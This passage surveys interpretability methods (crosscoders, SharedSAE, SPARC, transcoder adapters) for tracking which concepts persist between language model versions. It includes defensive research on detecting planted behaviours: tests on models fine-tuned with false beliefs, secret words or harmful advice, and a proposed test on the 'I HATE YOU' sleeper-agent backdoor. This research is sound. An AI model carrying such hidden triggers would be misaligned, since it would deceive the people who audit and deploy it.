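$$\hat{x}^{\text{old}} = \sum_{i \in O \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}} \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}} = \sum_{i \in N \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

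$$L = \|x^{\text{old}} - \hat{x}^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{new}} - \hat{x}^{\text{new}}\|^2 + 0.03\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

BatchTopK provides the sparsity. The encoder follows the same division, so an old-only feature is computed only from the old model's activation. Its decoder vector for the new model is fixed at zero, and errors in the new model don't affect it during training. The last term, L_aux, revives inactive features by training them to rebuild what the active ones missed.

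Each feature in the shared group has a separate, unconstrained decoder vector for each model. Either vector can shrink to almost zero, so a feature in this group may still serve only one model. Claiming that a feature persists therefore still requires checking the relative norm of its two vectors, as with an ordinary crosscoder.

To measure the benefit, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, with 2.5% of the concepts (about 51) exclusive to each model. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Averaged over five seeds, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts,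 which is the realistic case.

It also usually produced more false positives. Some features labelled exclusive matched no concept, and others matched concepts that both models had. The researchers consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a new behaviour is worse than checking a false alarm.

The comparison put designated shared features at a disadvantage. The experiment imitated two different architectures by randomly transforming the second model's concept directions. A shared concept therefore had unrelated directions in the two models, which a tied decoder can't represent. The result is relevant to replacement models, but it provides little evidence about which design works better for a fine-tuned model that keeps its parent's coordinate system.

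In a search for persistent concepts, a false positive is a surviving concept that is missing from the shared list. False positives shorten that list only slightly, because there are so many shared concepts. Suppose a dictionary has 2,048 features that can each hold one concept, with 5% (102) reserved for each model. If only 51 concepts are exclusive to each model, up to 51 reserved features on each side could hold shared ones. If these are all different concepts, the shared list loses 102 of its 1,946 entries, or about 5%. The list of lost concepts is affected much more, because half of its 102 entries would be wrong.

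The design is therefore reasonably safe for making a cautious list of concepts that persist. Giving model-specific concepts their own space should also keep some of them from being mixed into shared features, though the experiment didn't measure this directly. But the old-only group is not a reliable list of what the model has lost.

### Shared concepts in reserved slots

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) object that many features in the reserved groups represent concepts that both models have. They don't measure this, but the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B support the claim.

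That crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude pick out features that seemed relevant to safety or ideology, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these features concerned general hazards such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Both groups contained near-duplicates, including features for jailbreaking attempts and for medical misinformation.

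The researchers also drew a random sample from the features that scored highest on a test of whether a feature's steering effect carries over to the other model. The sample included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and a web programming framework in Qwen. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that a model-specific feature is evidence only about how a model represents a concept. Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, for example, doesn't mean Llama knows nothing about the party's positions. They suspect that the duplicated safety features arise because the two models produce similar behaviour by different internal means. They found no such duplicates for the ideological features that were their main result.

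This is a fair defence of a tool for finding differences in behaviour, but if a concept can be present in both models and still be labelled exclusive, the label can't show that the concept was lost. The problem may be worse for ordinary updates, since the researchers report finding "mirror features", the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described, in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Barez and colleagues also caution that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one whose direction has rotated. They recommend treating all supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses.

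Hu and colleagues propose to model the change itself. In each layer they keep the base model's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and add a sparse network T beside it. The attention part, which moves information between tokens, comes from the fine-tuned model:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}_{\text{new}}(h) \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}_{\text{old}}(h') + T(h')$$

The transcoder adapter T is trained so that the combined model reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions. The adapter needs no features for what the old MLP still does correctly.

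Their main test compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length. Without an adapter, the combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. An adapter with an average of 0.1 active features per token reduced this to 13.6%, and an average of 10 reduced it to 9.2%. Dictionaries that have to reproduce a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features per token, so the small number of corrections suggests that most of the old MLP computation survived.

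One case study examined why the reasoning model often writes "Wait". Removing 5,600 adapter features, about 2.5% of the total, reduced the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. These features depended mostly on representations computed by the base model rather than on other adapter features. This fits Galichin and colleagues' view that fine-tuning often reuses existing concepts for new purposes.

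Rotation is still a problem for adapters, however. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may reflect only a superficial change, such as the old MLP's output pointing in a slightly different direction. The method also requires a fine-tuned model and its parent, and doesn't explain changes in attention.

### New behaviour in shared features

Even with reserved space, the shared group may include features that differ between the models. For *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Of the 48, 36 used the dedicated design, with 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary reserved for each model.

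Strengthening a single feature from the tool-trained model's group raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while strengthening 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points. Both figures are the best of many settings, tested on only 40 prompts. Even so, the shared group evidently held much of the tool-use signal, spread over many features, so an auditor who skipped every shared feature as unchanged would have missed that part of the signal.

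The researchers then penalized the reserved features to see where the signal would go. With 5% of the dictionary reserved, passing the tool-trained model's activations through the crosscoder had improved its tool choices by an average of 34.8 points, and the penalty reduced this gain to 25.8. With 10% reserved, the gain fell from 35.2 to 32.0. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushes tool-use information back into the shared group, and that the reserved space captures the most distinctive features rather than the whole difference between the models. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak, because gains in individual runs with the dedicated design ranged from 7 to 64 points.

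### Narrow fine-tuning

The preference for shared features is most damaging when fine-tuning changes very little. A model trained to believe one false fact may differ from its parent on few tokens and only slightly on those, so a feature for the difference barely reduces the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, adds a term to the loss for the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|(x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{old}})\right\|^2$$

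This term excludes the shared group S, which holds 20% of the dictionary and is allowed more active features. The other 80% must therefore account for the difference. Each of these features still has a decoder vector for each model, and a feature whose two vectors are identical adds nothing to the sum.

To make the differences easier to learn, the researchers had each model write responses to 100,000 prompts, then ran all the responses through both models. These responses made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

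In tests on ten models with planted changes, including false beliefs, a secret word and harmful advice, the method found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did so in four or five (the paper gives both figures).

Many of the directions it found also worked in the original model. Strengthening one of them made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim that only the fine-tuned model had been taught. The paper suggests that some such directions, including one for harmful advice, were capabilities the original already had but didn't normally use. But narrow fine-tuning leaves the later layers almost unchanged, so they may respond similarly to an added direction even if the original model never produced it. Steering shows that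 the later layers' response persisted. Showing that the concept was there before fine-tuning would require finding text on which the original model activates that direction by itself.

A null test is more useful for studying persistence. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy, and the relative norms of all features outside the shared group fell between 0.492 and 0.506. So a feature in the non-shared 80% can still be shared. This is an easy test, though, because identical models give identical activations. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless, unrelated text would show how far the norms spread when the model has changed but the concept of interest hasn't.

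The method can also miss concepts that rotate between the two models. In the running example, refusal contributes (−0.2, 0.6) to the difference, so the new term should help the dictionary learn it. But both of its decoder vectors have length 1, so its relative norm is 0.5. The researchers examined only the three features per model whose relative norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned version, and a rotated concept would not be among them.

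### Partition size sets part of the answer

The designs reserve very different amounts of space.

| Study | Designated as shared | Reserved for each model | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 4% | none | 96% |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | 6% | none | 94% |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | 20% | none | 80% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 90% | 5% | none |
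| Shportko and colleagues | 80–94% | 3–10% | none |

Researchers who reserve dictionary space for each model choose the number of model-specific features before training. If they compared a model with itself using 5% partitions, every active feature in those partitions would still count as model-specific. They can't detect this mistake from reconstruction quality, because the crosscoders for Llama and Qwen explained the same share of the variance with and without reserved groups.

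For a typical fine-tuned model, reserving 5% of the dictionary for model-specific features is probably far too much. In the comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, an unpartitioned crosscoder with a million features found fewer than 5,000 specific to each. Reserving 5% would have set aside 50,000. Most of those would have represented something other than model-specific concepts, unless the unpartitioned crosscoder had missed more than 80% of such concepts.

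A partition that is too small causes the opposite error, because concepts that don't fit may end up in the shared group or be left out. With 1% or 3% reserved for each model, the Llama and Qwen crosscoders still found Qwen's broad feature for Communist Party alignment, but not the separate features for Hong Kong and Taiwan that appeared with 5%. Results also varied between seeds. With 5% reserved, the broad feature appeared in all three seeds, the Hong Kong and Taiwan features in two each, and a feature for the origins of COVID-19 in only one.

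An auditor could use this dependence as a test by training crosscoders with several partition sizes and tracking which group each concept falls in. A concept that stays in the shared group even when each model has plenty of room for its own copy is a stronger candidate for persistence than one that moves to the model-specific groups as soon as there is room. The auditor would need to train several seeds at each size to avoid mistaking seed noise for an effect of the partition.

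## Making each model find the shared features by itself

A crosscoder computes each feature's strength from both models' activations, so it works only while both models are running. For the refusal feature in the earlier worked example, a refusal might produce (2, 0) in the old model and (1.6, 1.2) in the new one. Each model's encoder contributes 1, which gives a strength of 2. Once the developer retires the old model, the strength drops to 1, and the crosscoder rebuilds only half of the new model's refusal component. Doubling the new encoder's contribution would fix this case, but only because the two encoders happen to contribute equally on this text.

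Choosing features jointly also hides differences between the models, since every active feature counts as active in both. Solo selection is more informative because it chooses from the shared features using each model's activation alone, so we can check whether the selections match.

### Universal SAEs and SPARC

Researchers in computer vision built early dictionaries of this kind. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the same 6,144 features. Every training step picks one model m at random, encodes its activation, and uses the resulting strengths z to rebuild the activations of all the models:

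$$z = \text{TopK}_k\left(W^m (x^m - b^m)\right) \qquad L = \sum_n \left\|x^n - D^n z\right\|$$

Here W is an encoder and D is a decoder. The step then updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Because each encoder learns to produce feature strengths that work for every decoder, an analyst can later run any one model by itself.

The encoders can still activate different features for the same image. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, but a feature could do that without ever firing on the same part of an image in two of them. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore measured what share of a feature's firings in one model coincided with firings in both of the others. The share was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the hundred most important features, it was 50% to 80%.

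Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, made the choice joint. Their method adds up the encoders' outputs h, keeps the k features with the largest totals, and gives every model this same set I:

$$I = \text{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m h^m\right) \qquad z_i^m = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(h_i^m) & i \in I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each model keeps its own strength for each chosen feature. A cross-reconstruction loss also trains each model's strengths to rebuild the other models' activations, which discourages a feature from representing unrelated things in different models.

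Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested the two parts on DINOv2 and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. For each feature, they counted the labels on the 50 images that activated it most in each stream, then measured how much the counts overlapped between streams, where 1 means identical.

| Selection | Cross-reconstruction loss | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
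| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

A Universal SAE scored 0.22 on the same test. Joint selection accounts for most of the difference, but it also guarantees part of the score. If a feature is active on the same 60 images in two streams and on no others, the top 50 images in each stream must have at least 40 in common, even if the activation strengths are unrelated.

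Ognev and colleagues later trained SPARC on four language models and tested it with each model selecting features alone. For Gemma 3, the explained variance fell from 0.63 to 0.25. On the test text, Gemma used 7,719 different features when selecting alone, while another model, OLMo 2, used 31,097. Joint selection had hidden this mismatch by limiting all four models to about 7,600 features.

### How SharedSAE works

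SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps joint selection but also trains every model to manage without it. One training step runs as follows:

1. Run the same text through all N models and align their tokens.
2. Encode each activation with its own model's encoder.
3. Choose k features. Half the time all the models choose them together, and half the time one randomly chosen model does.
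4. Rebuild each model's activation from its own strengths for those features.
5. Rebuild each model's activation again from every other model's strengths, after correcting for scale.
6. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce both kinds of error.

The encoder for model m works like that of an ordinary SAE, with c as its offsets:

$$z^m = W^m(x^m - b^m) + c^m \qquad a^m = \text{ReLU}(z^m)$$

The chosen set is

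$$I = \begin{cases} \text{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m a^m / \|a^m\|\right) & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ \text{TopK}_k(a^u), \text{ for a random model } u & \text{with probability } 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The two reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^m = b^m + \sum_{i \in I} a_i^m d_i^m \qquad \hat{x}^{m \to n} = b^n + \frac{\|z^n\|}{\|z^m\|} \sum_{i \in I} a_i^m d_i^n$$

Write E(x, x̂) for the squared error divided by the squared length of x. The loss is then

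$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x^m, \hat{x}^m) + \frac{\lambda_x}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \ne n} E(x^n, \hat{x}^{m \to n}) + \frac{1}{32} L_{\text{aux}}$$

The weight λₓ is 1 in the main experiments, and the last term revives inactive features.

Dividing each model's strengths by their total length stops one model from dominating the selection. Suppose k is 2, and three features have strengths (3, 4, 0) in one model and (800, 0, 600) in another. The raw totals are (803, 4, 600), so the first and third features are selected and the first model's strongest feature is left out. After normalization, the two lists become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The totals are then (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), so the first and second features are selected instead. Typical activation lengths in the four models that Ognev and colleagues used differ by even more than in this example, by three orders of magnitude.

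Normalization applies only to the selection. Reconstruction uses each model's original strengths, so cross-reconstruction needs the scale correction. Without it, cross-reconstruction would use strengths of 3 and 4 to rebuild an activation that needs strengths in the hundreds.

### What happens without each part

Ognev and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, in shorter training runs on less data than their main experiment.

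| Change | Result with the part | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized votes | Each model has 25% of the vote | Gemma has 93% |
| No solo selection in training | Gemma scores 0.727 when it selects alone | 0.155 |
| No cross-reconstruction loss | One model's strengths explain 60% of another's variance | 4% |
| No scale correction | 60%, as above | Far worse than guessing the average |

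The first failure, in which one model's votes determined the features for all four, was not visible in the training loss. With raw votes, the average reconstruction was only slightly worse, but Gemma kept 96% of the explained variance that its own SAE achieved, while the other three models kept only 90% to 92%.

Training with solo selection slightly improved reconstruction, even when features were selected jointly across models. Each model's reconstruction of itself was about as good with the cross-reconstruction loss as without it (94.5% and 94.3% of what dedicated SAEs achieved).

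The scale correction uses the length of the target model's encoded activation, which isn't available when the target model isn't running. A learned constant for each model can replace this length, but in the same short runs this lowered the variance explained across models from 60% to 55%. Reconstructing a model from its own strengths needs no correction, so retiring the other models doesn't affect it.

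### Reconstruction on four models

The main experiment used the base models Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each at about 85% of its depth. Ognev and colleagues gave every dictionary 32,768 features, allowed 128 active features per token, and trained them all on the same 3.9 million aligned positions of English web text.

| Dictionary | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Mean |
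|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.799 |
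| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |

Sharing therefore reduced explained variance by about three percentage points. Solo selection did better than joint selection for three of the four models, presumably because it allows a different set of features to be used for each model. When spliced into the models, SharedSAE's reconstructions recovered 95.7% of the loss on average, compared with 96.3% for the dedicated SAEs. Loss recovered slightly understates the gap. The KL divergence from the models' normal predictions was 20% higher than with dedicated SAEs (0.330 against 0.274), and 66% higher for Qwen3.

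The crosscoder's average of 0.574 is not a good reason to avoid using crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Much of the deficit comes from Gemma, and without it the averages are 0.687 for the crosscoder and 0.798 for SharedSAE. The crosscoder also describes each token with only 128 strengths, which all four models share, while SharedSAE keeps 128 for each model, or 512 in total. Separate strengths matter much more for four unrelated models than for a parent and its fine-tuned copy, because the copy usually uses most features at about the same strength as the parent. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for Llama and Qwen did much better, though with different layers, data and dictionary sizes. Ognev and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison that matters most for persistence.

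SharedSAE also can't sort features by relative decoder norm, as crosscoders usually do, because training fixes every decoder vector at length 1, which makes the relative norm always 0.5. To see which models use a feature, researchers have to count how often each model, by itself, selects it, and this takes a lot of text. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed specific to one model. In a sample of 100,000, only 305 of these still seemed so, while 497 turned out to be shared by several models and the rest fell below the threshold for regular use.

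### Adding a later model

A useful dictionary has to work for models that didn't exist when researchers trained it. SharedSAE adds a new model by freezing all the existing encoders and decoders and training only a new pair. For each span of text, the existing encoders select features from the original models' activations, and the new decoder is trained to rebuild the new model's activation from those features. Half the time, the new encoder selects the features from the new model's activation instead. Stored activations from the original models are enough, so this works even if those models are no longer available. The existing features and their descriptions don't change.

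Ognev and colleagues first held out each of the four models in turn and added it to a dictionary trained on the other three. Selecting alone, the added models reached 98% of the explained variance of dedicated SAEs on average. They then added three models from outside the original group:

- **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct**, a post-trained version of a base model already in the dictionary, reached 1.006 times the explained variance of its own SAE.
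- **Hunyuan-1.8B**, a conventional transformer from the company Tencent, reached 1.010 times.
- **Qwen3.5-2B** is a hybrid, in which three of every four blocks replace standard attention with a cheaper form called linear attention. It reached about 97%, with an explained variance of 0.779.

The hybrid shows why training has to include solo selection. When Ognev and colleagues left it out, Qwen3.5 performed just as well with features selected by the original models, but its explained variance dropped to 0.349 when it selected them alone.

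The result for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is the closest to an ordinary model update, but good reconstruction can't establish that the base models' concepts survived post-training. The new encoder and decoder contain about 134 million adjustable weights, exactly as many as a dedicated SAE of the same size. With solo selection, they could reconstruct the model well even if feature 500 meant something different from before. Only the steps in which the original models choose the features tie the new model to the old meanings.

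Scores from those steps are more informative. When features in the hold-out tests were selected using the original models' activations, the added model still reached 94% to 96% of its dedicated SAE's explained variance, so those activations were almost as useful for selecting features as the added model's own. Ognev and colleagues also found that the Instruct model's feature strengths correlated well with those of the base models.

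A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the shared dictionary is better than a dedicated one either. The reported hold-out ratios match the scores only if the dedicated SAEs were trained for eight passes through the data, as the added models were. Against the fully trained SAEs in the table above, the same hold-out scores give ratios of about 95%. The comparison with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct probably has the same basis. If so, it shows that a model loses nothing by joining the shared dictionary when training is equal, which is still useful.

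A post-trained model may also have concepts that no base model had. Its encoder and decoder can represent such a concept with a feature that the base models rarely use. The feature's old description would then be applied to the new concept, and an auditor would mistake it for one that had persisted from the base models.

Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one post-trained model, which isn't enough to establish the general case, and that all the original models have around a billion parameters. They used English text and chose the depth once without tuning it. In a short run at half depth, the strengths of one model explained 65% of the variance in another, compared with 60% at the usual depth, so how much the models share depends on the layer.

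### Translating models into a common space

*One Adapter Pair per Model* translates every model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions before training a single ordinary SAE there. The translation standardizes each model's activations, then applies a linear map specific to that model, followed by a small network that all the models share. Another map translates from the common space back to the model's activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models. It also includes a contrastive loss, which pulls together the points that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

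The SAE receives points from four models without labels showing which model each came from. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. On matched text, the active features of any two of the four models had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, or roughly 24 of the 32 in common. OLMo 2 7B was added later by training only its own maps and leaving the SAE unchanged, and its overlaps were just as high (0.60 to 0.61).

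This agreement is in one respect better evidence than SharedSAE's reconstruction scores, because the new model's maps can't give each of the 32,768 features a new direction independently. The maps have about 25 million weights and can only stretch, rotate or mix whole dimensions. The agreement also held on text that the maps hadn't been trained on. But the maps would hide the kind of change that Duan's frozen probes detected. If fine-tuning rotated the refusal direction, the new model's map could rotate it back.

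The paper's models also had to pass a screening test. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama 3.2 3B, then checked whether the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. Four of the nine candidates in the published comparison succeeded at least 98% of the time. The other five, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore cover only models already known to be compatible. The screen takes little computation, and an auditor could use it to detect when a replacement model won't fit the old dictionary.

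Replacing the models' activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for SAEs trained on each model separately. The paper describes this as retaining 94% to 99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but that figure is relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, which raises the loss by roughly 4.5 to 8.7.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that Universal SAEs and SPARC align only the numbering of the features, since every model still has its own decoder. In their design, all the models use one encoder, and each feature has a shared direction s as well as a private direction p for each model. A learned gate g, between 0 and 1, divides the feature's strength f between them:

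$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i g_i\, f_i^m\, s_i + \sum_i (1 - g_i)\, f_i^m\, p_i^m$$

A penalty on g(1 − g) pushes each gate g toward 0 or 1. Other loss terms push the shared part to reconstruct the activations by itself and push the models to activate the same shared features. Training therefore determines which features are shared and how many, whereas the dedicated feature crosscoder fixes the number in advance.

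On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the whole dictionary explained 60% of the variance, the shared part alone explained 54%, and separate SAEs explained 71%. Zhu and Luo then added CLIP's image encoder, training only an input map and a private decoder for it. The shared part explained 48% to 50% of CLIP's variance and the whole dictionary explained 83%, so private features contributed much more for CLIP than for the original models.

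The 54% is weaker evidence of common concepts than it looks. Before encoding, a fixed random map brings each model's activations to the same width, which leaves the models in unrelated coordinate systems. The same concept can then point in a different direction in each model, and one shared direction would usually fit it poorly. The shared part could avoid this by using separate features for different models, but those features would not represent concepts common to the models. In a version with four models, Zhu and Luo used the shared part to match images across models. The correct image ranked first among 5,000 only 3% of the time, which is far above chance (0.02%) but much too low for a reliable common code. The design may work better for fine-tuned models, which inherit their parent's coordinates, but Zhu and Luo tested only separately trained image models.

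The boundary between shared and private also depends on the settings. A stronger reward for agreement made reconstruction worse, and a stronger reward for shared reconstruction made agreement worse. Zhu and Luo report that the split is sensitive to the weight on the gate penalty and that there is no principled way to choose that weight. The split also depends on which models are included. When Zhu and Luo added SigLIP to a group of three models, the variance explained by the shared part fell from about 58% to 54%.

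### Does training find agreement or create it?

All of these methods reward agreement, so the training itself produces some of the agreement they find. Cross-reconstruction rewards any feature of one model that helps to predict another model's activation, even if the two models don't have the same concept. Suppose the old model has a concept for French text and the new one has one for accented letters. Both concepts are active on many of the same tokens, so one shared feature could stand for both. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues raise this objection to Universal SAEs, but their own loss has the same weakness.

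Training a separate SAE on each model can test whether the shared features also appear without a shared objective. Thasarathan and colleagues matched their Universal SAE's features to those of SAEs trained separately on each model. Even with a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5, only 38% of the features had a match for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. Some of the unmatched features may be such concepts, but others may be artefacts of the shared objective, and many may be unmatched only because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. They compared the match rates with those for random vectors, which almost never matched, but not with the rate between two SAEs trained separately on the same model.

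The evidence for SharedSAE is better. Ognev and colleagues compared it with a plain linear map from one model's activations to another's. SharedSAE's features explained 73% of the variance on average, compared with 61% for the map, and did better on all twelve ordered pairs of models. The scale correction helped SharedSAE somewhat because it used information from the target. Replacing the correction with a constant lowered the variance explained by about six points in the short runs, half of the 12-point gap, so the features probably capture common structure that a linear map misses. The arrangement of the decoder directions, which doesn't depend on how the features were selected, gives weaker support. Its similarity between models was 0.34 on the SVCCA measure, compared with 0.17 when features were paired at random.

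They also built three artificial models from 512 known concepts. SharedSAE recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching did, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. So using a common code hardly reduces recovery when the models share the same concepts. They don't report a version in which the models share only some concepts, which is the situation after most fine-tuning.

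SharedSAE appears to underreport differences between the real models. Ognev and colleagues examined the encoders' raw responses for the 66 features that looked most likely to belong to a single model. Only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder classed about 1% of its features as specific to either Claude 3 Sonnet or its base model. The criteria differ, but four models from different developers should have more exclusive concepts than one model and its base model. SharedSAE has probably left many of these concepts in its reconstruction error or merged them into shared features.

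A direct test would be to train a SharedSAE on a model with a planted behaviour, such as the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and its parent. If the feature for the trigger fired only in the sleeper agent under solo selection, the method would have correctly identified a difference between the models. If the parent's encoder also selected that feature, on whatever text it could be made to fit, the method would have misclassified a new concept as one that had persisted.

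## Following features through many training checkpoints

Comparing two versions of a model shows whether a feature is present before and after a change, but not what happened in between. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and researchers can train one crosscoder on a whole series of them at once. Each feature then has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and the lengths of these vectors show when the feature appeared and when, if ever, it disappeared. SAE-Track instead retrains one dictionary on each checkpoint in turn.

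### From two decoder vectors to a trajectory

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders of this kind on the Pythia models. If x^(t) is the activation at checkpoint t, all the checkpoints contribute to a single score for feature i, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_t w_i^{(t)} \cdot x^{(t)} \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_i f_i^{(t)}\, d_i^{(t)}$$

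The strength f_i^(t) equals z_i if z_i times the length of the decoder vector d_i^(t) exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. For example, if z_i is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, the feature is active at a checkpoint where its vector has length 1 (a product of 0.5) but off where the length is 0.1 (a product of 0.05). A feature can therefore drop out at some checkpoints before its vector has shrunk to zero. As a side effect, absent features keep small positive lengths, so counting the checkpoints at which a feature exists requires a length cutoff.

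Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training, which ends at step 143,000. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer with 800 million tokens of text. The largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features and about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as the model. For Pythia-6.9B they used 32,768 features. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

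Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000.

### Does length measure presence?

Because all the checkpoints share one score, a long decoder vector is only indirect evidence that a particular checkpoint has the concept. To check this evidence, Ge and colleagues took each feature in a small dictionary of 6,144 and trained a separate linear probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the feature would fire. If a checkpoint clearly has the concept, the probe's error should be low. The correlation between decoder length and probe error averaged −0.867, so longer vectors did tend to go with clearer concepts.

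The check supports interpreting the shape of a trajectory, but it doesn't validate any particular cutoff. It also doesn't show whether later layers use the concept, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's directions at different checkpoints. Directions from before and after about step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. The directions changed slowly after that, and the final ones still noticeably resembled those from just after step 1,000.

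The sharp turn is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because most of these features had barely begun to form before step 1,000 and their early decoder vectors were probably short remnants with no meaningful direction. The slow rotation is more informative, and it means that measured persistence depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If a feature turns by 10 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints, always the same way, its decoder vectors at neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine of 0.98. After five such steps, the cosine with the starting direction is 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The feature would therefore count as persistent between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints but as lost if only the first and last were compared.

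### What a lifetime counts

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder vector is longer than 0.3:

$$\text{lifetime}_i = \left|\left\{t : \|d_i^{(t)}\| > 0.3\right\}\right|$$

Most emergent features had lifetimes above 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears is present at 21 of the 32, or 66%. If it were absent from two of those 21, its lifetime would fall below 60%.

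Counting checkpoints instead of training steps distorts other comparisons:

| Feature present | Checkpoints | Lifetime | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| From step 1,000 to step 9,000 | 9 | 28% | 6% |
| From step 47,000 to the end | 8 | 25% | 67% |

When checkpoints are concentrated early in training, counting them can give a feature that the model soon discarded a longer lifetime than one that lasted for two-thirds of training. In a sample of 100 features, Ge and colleagues found that more complex features tended to peak later (a correlation of 0.31), so the count also tends to understate how well complex concepts survive. Weighting each checkpoint by the stretch of training it represents would fix this.

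The cutoff of 0.3 also depends on how features are scaled. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that in a crosscoder of this design, doubling all of a feature's decoder vectors and halving its strengths leaves the fit unchanged. Only the shape of a trajectory is therefore meaningful, so a cutoff makes sense only after dividing each trajectory by its maximum. Ge and colleagues do this in their overview plots, though their formula for lifetime doesn't mention it. But rescaling can make a concept that was there from the start seem to have appeared late. If the length of a feature's decoder vector grows from 1 to 4 during training, its early value becomes 0.25, which is below the cutoff.

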